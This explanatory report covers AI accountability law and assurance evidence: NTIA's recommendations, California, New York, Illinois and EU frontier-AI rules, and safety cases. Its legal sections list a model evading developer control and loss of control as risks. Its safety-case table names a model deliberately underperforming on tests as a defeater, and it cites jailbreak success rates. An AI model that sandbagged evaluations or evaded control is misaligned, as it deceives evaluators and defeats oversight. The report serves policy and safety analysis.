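# Assurance evidence for AI safety and security in accountability law

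## What accountability and assurance mean for AI

AI accountability means making companies answer for the risks and harms of the AI systems they build or use. It requires a company to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, usually a regulator or a court. Recent laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois apply this idea by requiring companies to produce evidence, including published safety rules, incident reports and test results. Assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system or company meets stated claims or standards. It produces assurance evidence, which consists of the tests, documents, records and independent findings that support a claim of safety or security.

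Most of the duties fall on developers and deployers, and one company can be both. A developer, which EU law calls a "provider", trains or supplies a model or system. A deployer uses an AI system in its own activities, as a hospital does when it runs a model to pick patients for extra care.

### Why a company's word is not enough

The developer of an AI system knows far more about it than anyone else. It holds the training data, test results and incident records, and it chooses which tests to run. When a regulator asks whether the system is safe, the developer also has the strongest financial interest in answering yes.

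*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from past disasters, including the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX-8. Boeing had added a new subsystem to the airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, pilots did not know about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Even if the tanker data were accurate, they came from a different aircraft, and Boeing was under commercial pressure when it argued that the difference did not matter. An AI developer can make a similar argument from good test results in a setting unlike the one in which people will use the product.

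### The accountability chain

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published its *AI Accountability Policy Report* in March 2024. The report treats accountability as a chain that starts with information, in the form of documentation, disclosures and access to the system for outsiders. Independent evaluators use that information to run audits and red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Their findings then lead to consequences through regulation, legal liability or pressure from customers.

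The report grew out of NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), which drew more than 1,400 responses. About 175 came from organisations, and nearly half of those were from industry.

Accountability requires both disclosure and someone who can act on it. The overview chapter of NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) gives the example of a rule that makes companies disclose details of their training data and the limits of their systems' performance. Such a rule does not make anyone accountable unless a regulator, a litigant or a customer acts on what the company discloses, which is why NTIA calls disclosure an accountability "input". The chapter cites the philosophers Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who describe accountability as a relation between an agent, who justifies its conduct, and a forum, which asks questions and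 passes judgment. A safety report has no forum if nobody with any power reads it. Equally, a regulator who can levy fines but cannot see test records has little to base a fine on.

*AI nutrition labels*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's commentary on the NTIA report, points out that deployers often lack the information they need to judge whether a model suits their purpose, and that developers may not know how their customers are using it.

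To address the imbalance, NTIA argued in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), another chapter of the report, that companies should have to prove that their systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it for as long as the systems are in use. Otherwise, the burden of proof falls on regulators with few resources or on people whom a system has already harmed.

The report made eight recommendations to the federal government. Three concerned guidance: guidelines for audits and auditors, standard formats for disclosure, and work on how liability rules apply to AI. Two were to provide money and people for testing infrastructure and research. The last three, which were firmer, were that agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed, and that the government should build capacity to oversee AI across sectors (for example, with registries of high-risk uses,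 incidents and audits) and demand sound assurance practices from its suppliers.

In its *Recommendations* (2024), NTIA also thought AI auditing was still too immature for a requirement covering every high-risk system to be feasible. But it expected requirements to help auditing mature faster, so it suggested delaying some of them rather than dropping them.

### What became of the recommendations

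NTIA's recommendations for support have fared better than its recommendations for mandatory requirements. NTIA had built on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded. His administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) explained that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". NTIA had also urged Congress to fund the new US AI Safety Institute, which survived under another name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes how the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on the potential of commercial AI and a light touch on regulation.

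CAISI kept testing models, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). In January 2026, Congress approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI. But much of its work depends on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests.

Executive order EO 14409, issued in June 2026, kept that arrangement voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause that rules out reading the relevant section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order creates a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. It asks participating developers whose models cross the threshold to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The Federation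 of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors because they do not depend on developers for money.

The public cannot judge the testing framework either. The White House finalised it in August 2026 without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the federal AI testing centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. So the federal government now does a good deal of evaluation, but outsiders cannot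 check its terms and it has no licensing power behind it. States have instead created binding duties written for frontier developers, who make the most capable general-purpose models.

### Assurance and the kinds of assessment

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes three steps, in which an organisation measures how a system behaves, evaluates the results against a benchmark or standard, and communicates the findings to people who need them. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) gives the aim as "justified confidence" that a system works in context as its makers claim. The word "justified" matters because a polished report can raise confidence without giving anyone a reason for it.

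Auditing, impact assessment, evaluation and assurance have distinguishable meanings. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found that practitioners nonetheless treat the terms as interchangeable, and so expect different things from the same exercise.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The classified cyber benchmark under EO 14409 is an example. The result of an evaluation describes the model, but someone still has to decide what level of capability is acceptable.

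An audit is an independent check of a company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. In a bias audit, an outside firm might examine the applications a lender's credit model receives and the decisions it makes, looking for unfair differences between groups. NTIA uses the word only for independent work, though some writers also apply it to companies' checks of themselves. A few laws already require audits, such as the EU's rules for the largest online platforms.

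An impact assessment examines how a system will affect people, usually before anyone uses it. Canada requires public bodies to do one. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), the Canadian tool was an online questionnaire with 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation, and the project team itself judged how serious the risks were.

A conformity assessment shows that a product meets specified requirements before it goes on sale. The EU AI Act requires one for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Certification adds a statement from an independent body that something has met criteria fixed in advance. For example, the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies an organisation's basic defences against cyberattack.

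Certification becomes licensing when the law forbids release without it, and commenters to NTIA disagreed about whether to go that far. OpenAI supported licences for future generations of the most capable models. Engine, a startup advocacy group, warned that licensing could create a "regulatory moat" around large companies that could afford the process. NTIA accepted that certifying every AI system would be impractical, but did not settle how to balance proof against competition.

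The name of an exercise is a poor guide to what it can establish. Bogen instead sorts assessments by how specific the question is and how independent the assessor is. Red-teaming shows why specificity matters. An exercise meant to discover unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who are free to explore, while one meant to check whether a particular safeguard holds may need specialists and a fixed protocol. If the second exercise finds no problems, that is no evidence that the first would find none.

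Assessors may have to trade independence for access to the system. Employees have privileged access and can investigate thoroughly, but their employer decides what they investigate and what happens to their findings. Outsiders can publish unwelcome findings, but only if they have enough access to produce them. Bogen concludes that internal and external assessors should share findings with each other, since neither can do the whole job.

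### From biased decisions to severe risks

Algorithmic accountability began with unfair decisions about individuals. One much-cited case, which Kroll and colleagues retell, involved a model that American healthcare organisations used to choose patients for extra care. The model used each patient's past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but missed it because it came from their choice of measure.

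The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act aims at cases like this. Its sponsors first introduced it in 2019, as EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supports the bill, notes, and they have brought it back since. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) would apply to automated systems that inform "critical decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and healthcare. It would cover companies with more than $50 million in average annual receipts or identifying data on more than a million consumers, along with many smaller firms that supply them. (The bill defines "deploy" to include selling or licensing a system, so some of the companies it treats as deploying are developers in the ordinary sense.)

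A covered company would have to assess a system's impact before and after deploying it. It would compare how the system performs in testing and in the field, and look for differences by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics. If it found that the system was likely to seriously harm consumers, it would have to try to remove or reduce that harm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would receive a summary before the system was first used and another every year.

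The bill's main weakness is that the company would write the full assessment itself and would not have to show the FTC or the public anything beyond the summary. Companies would have to consult independent outsiders, but only "to the extent possible". The bill would still require more than federal law does now, but Congress has not passed it. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists the Senate version as pending in committee, and LegiScan shows the same status for the House version.

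In 2023, the subject quickly widened from discrimination to include safety and security. In April, four federal agencies pledged to enforce existing law against discriminatory automated systems. By July, the leading developers had promised the White House that they would red-team their models and invest in cybersecurity, as NTIA recounts. Biden's order in October used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies training the largest models share certain safety test results with the government. NTIA's March 2024 report grouped fairness, privacy, safety and security under the heading "trustworthy AI".

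Kroll and colleagues object to this wider scope, arguing that talk of existential risk from hypothetical future systems draws attention away from how harm arises in real ones. Their warning is fair for speculative scenarios, but it applies less to the risks that now drive policy. According to Goldman, the Trump administration moved towards testing in 2026 because an existing model, Anthropic's Mythos, could find and exploit security vulnerabilities. The wider scope does make evidence harder to get. An auditor looking for bias can count decisions that a system has already made, whereas someone assessing the risk of a catastrophe has to reason about an event that may never have happened.

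### Safety and security

Safety means avoiding significant harm from an AI system, whether the harm comes from accident or misuse. Security means protecting the system, its weights and its data from unauthorised access, theft, tampering or disruption. Either can fail without the other. For example, a chatbot may give a customer dangerous medical advice although nobody has breached its security, or a thief may copy a model that has never harmed anyone.

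The second kind of failure, such as theft of a model's weights, can invalidate the evidence about the first. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. Many safeguards operate on the developer's servers, separately from the weights. They include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious use, and the power to close an account. None of these apply when a thief runs the weights on other hardware. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does change the weights, so a stolen copy keeps the refusals, but further training can weaken or remove them. The developer cannot patch or recall the stolen copy. A test showing that the model is safe with its filters is therefore evidence only about that setup, and relying on it assumes that the weights will not be stolen.

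AI safety and security affect each other. Someone who tampers with training data may plant harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and a model that is good at finding software flaws endangers the security of other people's systems.

Testing the model alone leaves out much of what determines whether a system is safe. Kroll and colleagues describe safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations around the software, and point out that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. Rob van der Veer, a software security specialist whom Goldman interviewed, agrees that vetting models helps expose obvious weaknesses, but he advises anyone building on a model to design the system assuming the model can still fail. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a security nonprofit, is more worried about risks inside the developers'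 own models, which outsiders cannot reach. His institute identified 23 such security risks, which only the developers manage, and he wants regulators to open those models to scrutiny.

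## Which safety and security risks the laws cover

A general duty to make AI "safe" would be hard to enforce, because nobody could say when a company had met it. To turn the concern into a duty, lawmakers have to name a risk, set a threshold for the models they want to cover, and make someone responsible. California did this in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first US law on frontier AI safety. The legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), start from a broad worry about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The sections that follow define a "catastrophic risk", cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and put the duties on the companies that train them. (An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers.)

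The California legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since copied SB 53's main definitions almost word for word. The EU's AI Act, which is older, covers more models and a wider range of harms.

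### How the thresholds compare

Summaries of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act give different thresholds because the legislature rewrote them after the governor signed the first version. That version, signed in December 2025, applied to models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). It also covered some smaller models with similar capabilities if their computing cost more than $5 million. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* adds that a "large developer" was one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

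The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The law now in the state's code, set out in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), uses California's tests of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and has no test based on computing costs. The amendment also moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

The enacted texts compare as follows.

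| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption; the Commission can also designate models |
| **Revenue threshold for the fullest duties** | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Same as California | Same as California | None |
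| **Harm threshold** | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same as California | Same as California | No figure; the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale |
| **Listed risks** | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Same as California | Same as California | In the Code of Practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
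| **Responsible party** | Developer | Developer | Developer | Provider (developer) |
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |

The Illinois dates come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. In the EU, the Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine developers only in August 2026, a year after the duties began (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes that year as a grace period in which developers could work with the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.

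The compute thresholds also work differently. In the three states, a model that has used fewer than 10^26 operations is outside the law, however dangerous it is. In the EU, crossing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, under *Article 51* in its online edition of the AI Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists some of the factors the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data.

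All four laws put these duties on developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that New York does not count companies as frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. A hospital that only uses another company's frontier model therefore has no duties under New York's RAISE Act, although EU law has separate rules for high-risk uses. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

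### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

The three states define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
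- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition gives figures for how severe the harm must be, but not for how likely it must be. A developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of a hundred deaths still has to decide whether that risk is "material".

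The single-incident requirement also narrows what the laws cover. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, and 200 of them die in separate cases over a year. That is well above 50 deaths, but they do not come from one incident, and giving bad advice is not among the listed kinds of conduct.

The definition has another gap for cyberattacks. On a plain reading, it covers an attack that a model carries out by itself but not one in which a criminal directs the model at each step, because the clause on cyberattacks requires the absence of meaningful human oversight and the clause on expert-level help applies only to weapons. An attack that shut down a power grid might therefore fall outside the definition because a person was in charge of it. This is odd, since the California legislature named AI-enabled hacking as one of the dangers in its findings.

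The states exclude some risks. One exclusion covers information that the public could already find, in much the same form, without using a foundation model (a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks). If a model repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook, the developer need not treat that as a catastrophic risk. A competitor's model giving the same answer is not enough for the exclusion to apply. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model gathers scattered facts, corrects the errors and arranges them into usable instructions. Each fact may be public even if the finished instructions are not, and the laws do not specify how similar the public version must be.

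Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military uses. The states also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

A fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion either, because New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 both exclude lost equity value from property damage. Without this exclusion, an incident that did little physical damage could cross the threshold if investors panicked.

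### Systemic risk in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk without a casualty figure. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model.

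The definition alone would leave a developer unsure what to test for. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways, but those that sign must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** a model could make it much easier to carry out an attack, make an attack much worse, or contribute to an accident.
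- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model could be used to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

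The first three risks overlap with those in the state laws, but the EU defines them more broadly. Cyber offence includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors, so it covers a criminal who directs a model through an attack. Loss of control is a risk to be assessed even if it would injure nobody. Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the states' definition. For example, a campaign that used a model to mislead millions of voters could damage an election without killing anyone or destroying any property.

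Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. The Code gives examples, including risks to privacy, public mental health, non-discrimination and democratic processes. But the developer decides which of these are systemic for its own model, and it has a commercial reason to keep the list short. The AI Office may find it harder to prove that a developer wrongly left out a risk when there is no figure to measure against.

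### Where security comes in

These laws address security mainly as a way to prevent other harms. The state definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its use, so a developer must consider what could happen if someone stole the weights. Large developers must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The Code of Practice treats vulnerability to theft as a source of systemic risk and requires signatories to adopt security measures.

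In all three states, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, is a "critical safety incident" under the relevant clause only if it results in death or bodily injury. According to the California State Assembly's (2025) analysis of the state's bill, its drafters narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model and keep it for months before the theft became reportable under that clause, and by then a report would be too late to help anyone recover the weights.

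### One developer at two levels of revenue

A hypothetical developer had $600 million in revenue last year and offers one general-purpose model in the EU and all three states. It trained the model with 3×10^26 operations, three times the states' threshold and 30 times the EU's.

In California, the company is a "large frontier developer", so it must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents.

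From January 2027, New York will require much the same, and will also require the company to file a disclosure statement identifying itself and its main owners. Illinois will require a similar statement from the same date, and will add a safety framework and a yearly independent audit in 2028.

Now suppose the same company had only $400 million in revenue. The model and its dangers are unchanged, but the company is just a "frontier developer". In California it must still publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the transparency report need only contain basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. The company no longer has to publish a safety framework or a summary of its tests for bioweapons risk, though it may have run the same tests.

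New York's main civil penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation, apply to large frontier developers, and so do those in SB 315. The smaller company would have duties in New York, but the attorney general could not use the main penalty provision to fine it for breaking them.

The company's position in the EU is the same at either level of revenue. It must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, as Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112* sets out. It must then assess and reduce systemic risks unless it can show that the model poses none. The Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, but a company's size does not determine whether its model poses systemic risk.

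Under the state laws, a company's revenue includes that of its affiliates, so a $400 million subsidiary of a large technology group would still count as large. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grows past $500 million during 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until 2028. If the $600 million company had used 5×10^25 operations for its model, none of the state laws would apply to it, but the EU's presumption still would.

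### The case for narrow thresholds

The main argument for narrow thresholds is that a small company may not have the staff to write a framework, run risk assessments and report to several governments. The California legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Narrow thresholds also help regulators, who can read a handful of reports closely but might leave several hundred unread.

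Compute has a practical advantage over more direct measures of danger because a developer can know before training how much it will use. A company must reserve computing power for a large model long before it can test what the model will do. California has told its Department of Technology, when reviewing the definitions, to consider whether companies can apply them before training and whether outsiders can verify the result. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to the actual concern, but nobody could apply it until the model had been trained, and the developer would control most of the evidence.

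Regulating too early is also a risk. An earlier California State Assembly analysis quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. The same passage warns that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared.

### The case against them

Critics can object that the laws leave out some serious harms. An AI system that kills 40 people in one accident does not meet the states' casualty threshold, and neither does one that harms thousands of people in separate incidents. Victims may still be able to sue, since New York's act preserves duties and remedies under other laws. But the frontier laws do not require developers to look for these risks in advance, so the evidence may not exist when someone needs it.

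The revenue threshold is harder to defend than the compute threshold. California's bill originally set it at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's 2025 analysis. The figure reflects a political compromise, and revenue does not measure how dangerous a model is. It is also an unreliable measure of what a company can afford, since a start-up can raise billions from investors before it sells much. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that it may then need to legislate further.

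Compute is a better guide to capability, but still a rough one. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it only "one of the relevant approximations". As training methods improve, developers can get the same capability from fewer operations. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2×10^26 operations to produce today and the requirement halves every year. After two years it would take 5×10^25, so a new model with the same capability would fall outside the state laws although it would be no safer. The thresholds also count only training compute. A released model may be more capable when it has more compute to work through a problem, and the Code of Practice tells signatories to account for this when they assess risk.

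The EU has the opposite problem, because its lower threshold covers a growing number of models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but it had not committed to a change. In late July 2026, the threshold in the AI Act was still 10^25.

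The EU's error is the easier of the two to correct. A developer whose model is harmless can contest the presumption. The Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. The states have no comparable way to bring in a single dangerous model. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the compute and revenue definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. The required review does not cover the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

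## Safety cases: arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case sets out, step by step, why people can accept the risk of using a system for a stated purpose and in a stated setting, with evidence for each step of the argument. Suppose a developer reports that novices using its model solved 11 out of 40 hacking exercises. A regulator cannot tell from that number whether the model is safe to release, because the exercises may be much easier than real attacks, or novices might solve 11 without the model. A safety case would explain what the score means and how high it would have to be before the company held the model back.

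*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a safety case from a collection of test results and from a checklist of good practices. A company can follow every item on a checklist and still release a dangerous system, so a safety case has to reach a conclusion about the risk itself. It also starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer. The developer normally writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. Someone else reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator.

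### How a safety case fits together

Buhl and colleagues list objectives, arguments, evidence and scope as the four components of a safety case. In their example, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope is the setting in which the argument holds. For instance, a case may apply only while people use the model through the developer's servers, where staff can monitor use. If the developer later publishes the weights, it needs a new case.

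Many AI safety cases use a format called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. The author starts with a broad claim that no single test could prove, and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses two ways of doing this. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk can be split into one claim about phishing, one about malware, and so on. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to test with a similar one that is easier to test, such as a claim about exercises instead of real attacks.

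Decomposition works only if the list of parts is complete, and substitution works only if the exercises resemble real attacks. The format requires the author to state these assumptions as separate claims, so a reviewer can challenge them.

A defeater is a fact that would undermine a step in the argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. Unexpected turbulence at a higher altitude would defeat that claim, even if the wind readings on the ground were accurate.

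### From nuclear power to frontier AI

The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Other industries mostly relied on rules for product design. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of the whole system. British regulations of 1992 required safety cases for offshore installations, and the method also spread to aviation, defence, railways and autonomous vehicles. By 2014, about three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows the argument as a diagram.

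The long record of safety cases is weaker evidence for them than it seems. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Disasters are rare, so it is hard to show that a particular safety case prevented one.

Researchers began adapting the method to frontier AI in 2024, when the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) made it a research priority. Goemans and colleagues, some of whom worked there, describe several arguments that a developer could make about a harmful action:

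- **Inability:** the model cannot do it, even without safeguards.
- **Control:** the model cannot do it with the existing safeguards in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model may be able to do it but will consistently behave well.

The template uses an inability argument because it is the simplest to make and developers were already relying on it, often implicitly.

### A worked case: help for novice hackers

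This case is a simplified version of that template, with invented numbers. A developer wants to offer a model through its own servers, and its top claim is that the model does not materially help novices carry out cyberattacks. The developer defines a novice as someone with no technical expertise in security, and counts help as material if it raises novices to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

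The developer first divides cyberattacks into known and novel kinds. It can test for the known kinds but can't write tests for attacks nobody has thought of, so for those it relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

For known kinds of risk, the developer describes who might attack, how, and what they might target. In one such "risk model", a novice finds and exploits software flaws in a power grid. The developer concentrates on the easiest attacks that could do serious harm, reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

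Volunteers cannot be allowed to attack a real power grid, so 40 "capture-the-flag" exercises serve as a substitute. In each exercise, the player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. The exercises are easy to grade because the player either finds the text or does not.

The developer then needs to know what people can do without the model. Using only internet search, novices solve 8 exercises and apprentices solve 20. The developer sets its limit at 15, five below the apprentices' score, to leave a safety margin.

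Finally, the developer runs the tests, and novices working with the model solve 11 exercises. The developer also builds an agent, a program that lets the model use hacking tools and work through a task largely by itself, and the agent solves 13. Both results are below 15, so the developer concludes that the model does not materially help novices with this kind of attack. Novices still solve three more exercises with the model than without it, so the conclusion depends on how the developer defined "material".

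Each step needs an assumption and has at least one defeater.

| Step | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate known from novel attacks** | Monitoring will catch novel attacks in time | Harm spreads before anyone notices, or the company is reluctant to withdraw a profitable model |
| **Choose the risk models** | The list includes the easiest routes to serious harm | Governments know of an easier method but keep it secret |
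| **Substitute exercises for attacks** | Results on the exercises predict success in real attacks | The developer picked exercises that the model does badly on |
| **Set the limit** | Volunteers perform as real attackers would | Real attackers are more determined or have more time |
| **Run the tests** | Testers drew out the model's full ability | Outsiders have better tools, or the model deliberately underperforms |

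Some of these defeaters have partial remedies. Outside experts can check the choice of exercises, and setting the limit lower leaves room for better tools. But Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for some assumptions, including that they have found every important reason a test might understate a model's ability.

A defeater can also appear after release. Suppose three months later someone publishes a better agent program, and novices who use it with the model solve 17 exercises. The model has not changed, but the result is now above the limit, so the developer can no longer rely on its argument and has to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model.

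The template treats each claim as either true or false, which can make the conclusion look more certain than it is. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability instead. If the five steps in the table were independent and each had a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all five were sound would be about 59% (0.9⁵).

Inability arguments are also becoming harder to make. The developer of a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos would have to argue instead that its safeguards stop novices from getting help with hacking. That is difficult too. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time in 2025, although the success rate had been falling.

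### Templates and defeater cards

Researchers in 2026 have tried to make safety cases easier to build and check. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort claims into three types, arguments into five types and evidence into seven families. The types can overlap, and a single case may use many of them. The classification is meant to make safety cases more consistent, because one company's "robustness claim" may mean something different from another's.

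They also provide templates and reusable argument patterns for common AI problems. One pattern is for systems whose answers nobody can mark as simply right or wrong. A developer can argue that such a system adds no risk compared with the people or software it replaces. This is often the only comparison available, but it is weak if nobody checked that the old process was safe. Another pattern is for models that change after release. It matters most to companies that build on someone else's model, because the supplier may update the model without telling them.

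Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, which they turned into a standard card covering who, what, when, where, why and how. For the new agent program in the worked case, a card would record who discovered the problem and their expertise, which version of the model it affected, how serious it was, what the developer did and what risk remained. It would also include objections that reviewers raised and the developer rejected, so that a later auditor could judge whether the developer had good reasons for rejecting them. The idea is sensible but has had little testing. Both case studies concern cyber-physical systems, such as drones, and the researchers have not yet done user studies.

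Better records help only if someone resolves the problems recorded in them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) concludes that a safety case published by Phuong and colleagues in 2025 was not sound, partly because of unresolved defeaters. Phuong and colleagues had identified some of these defeaters themselves, and outside reviewers found others.

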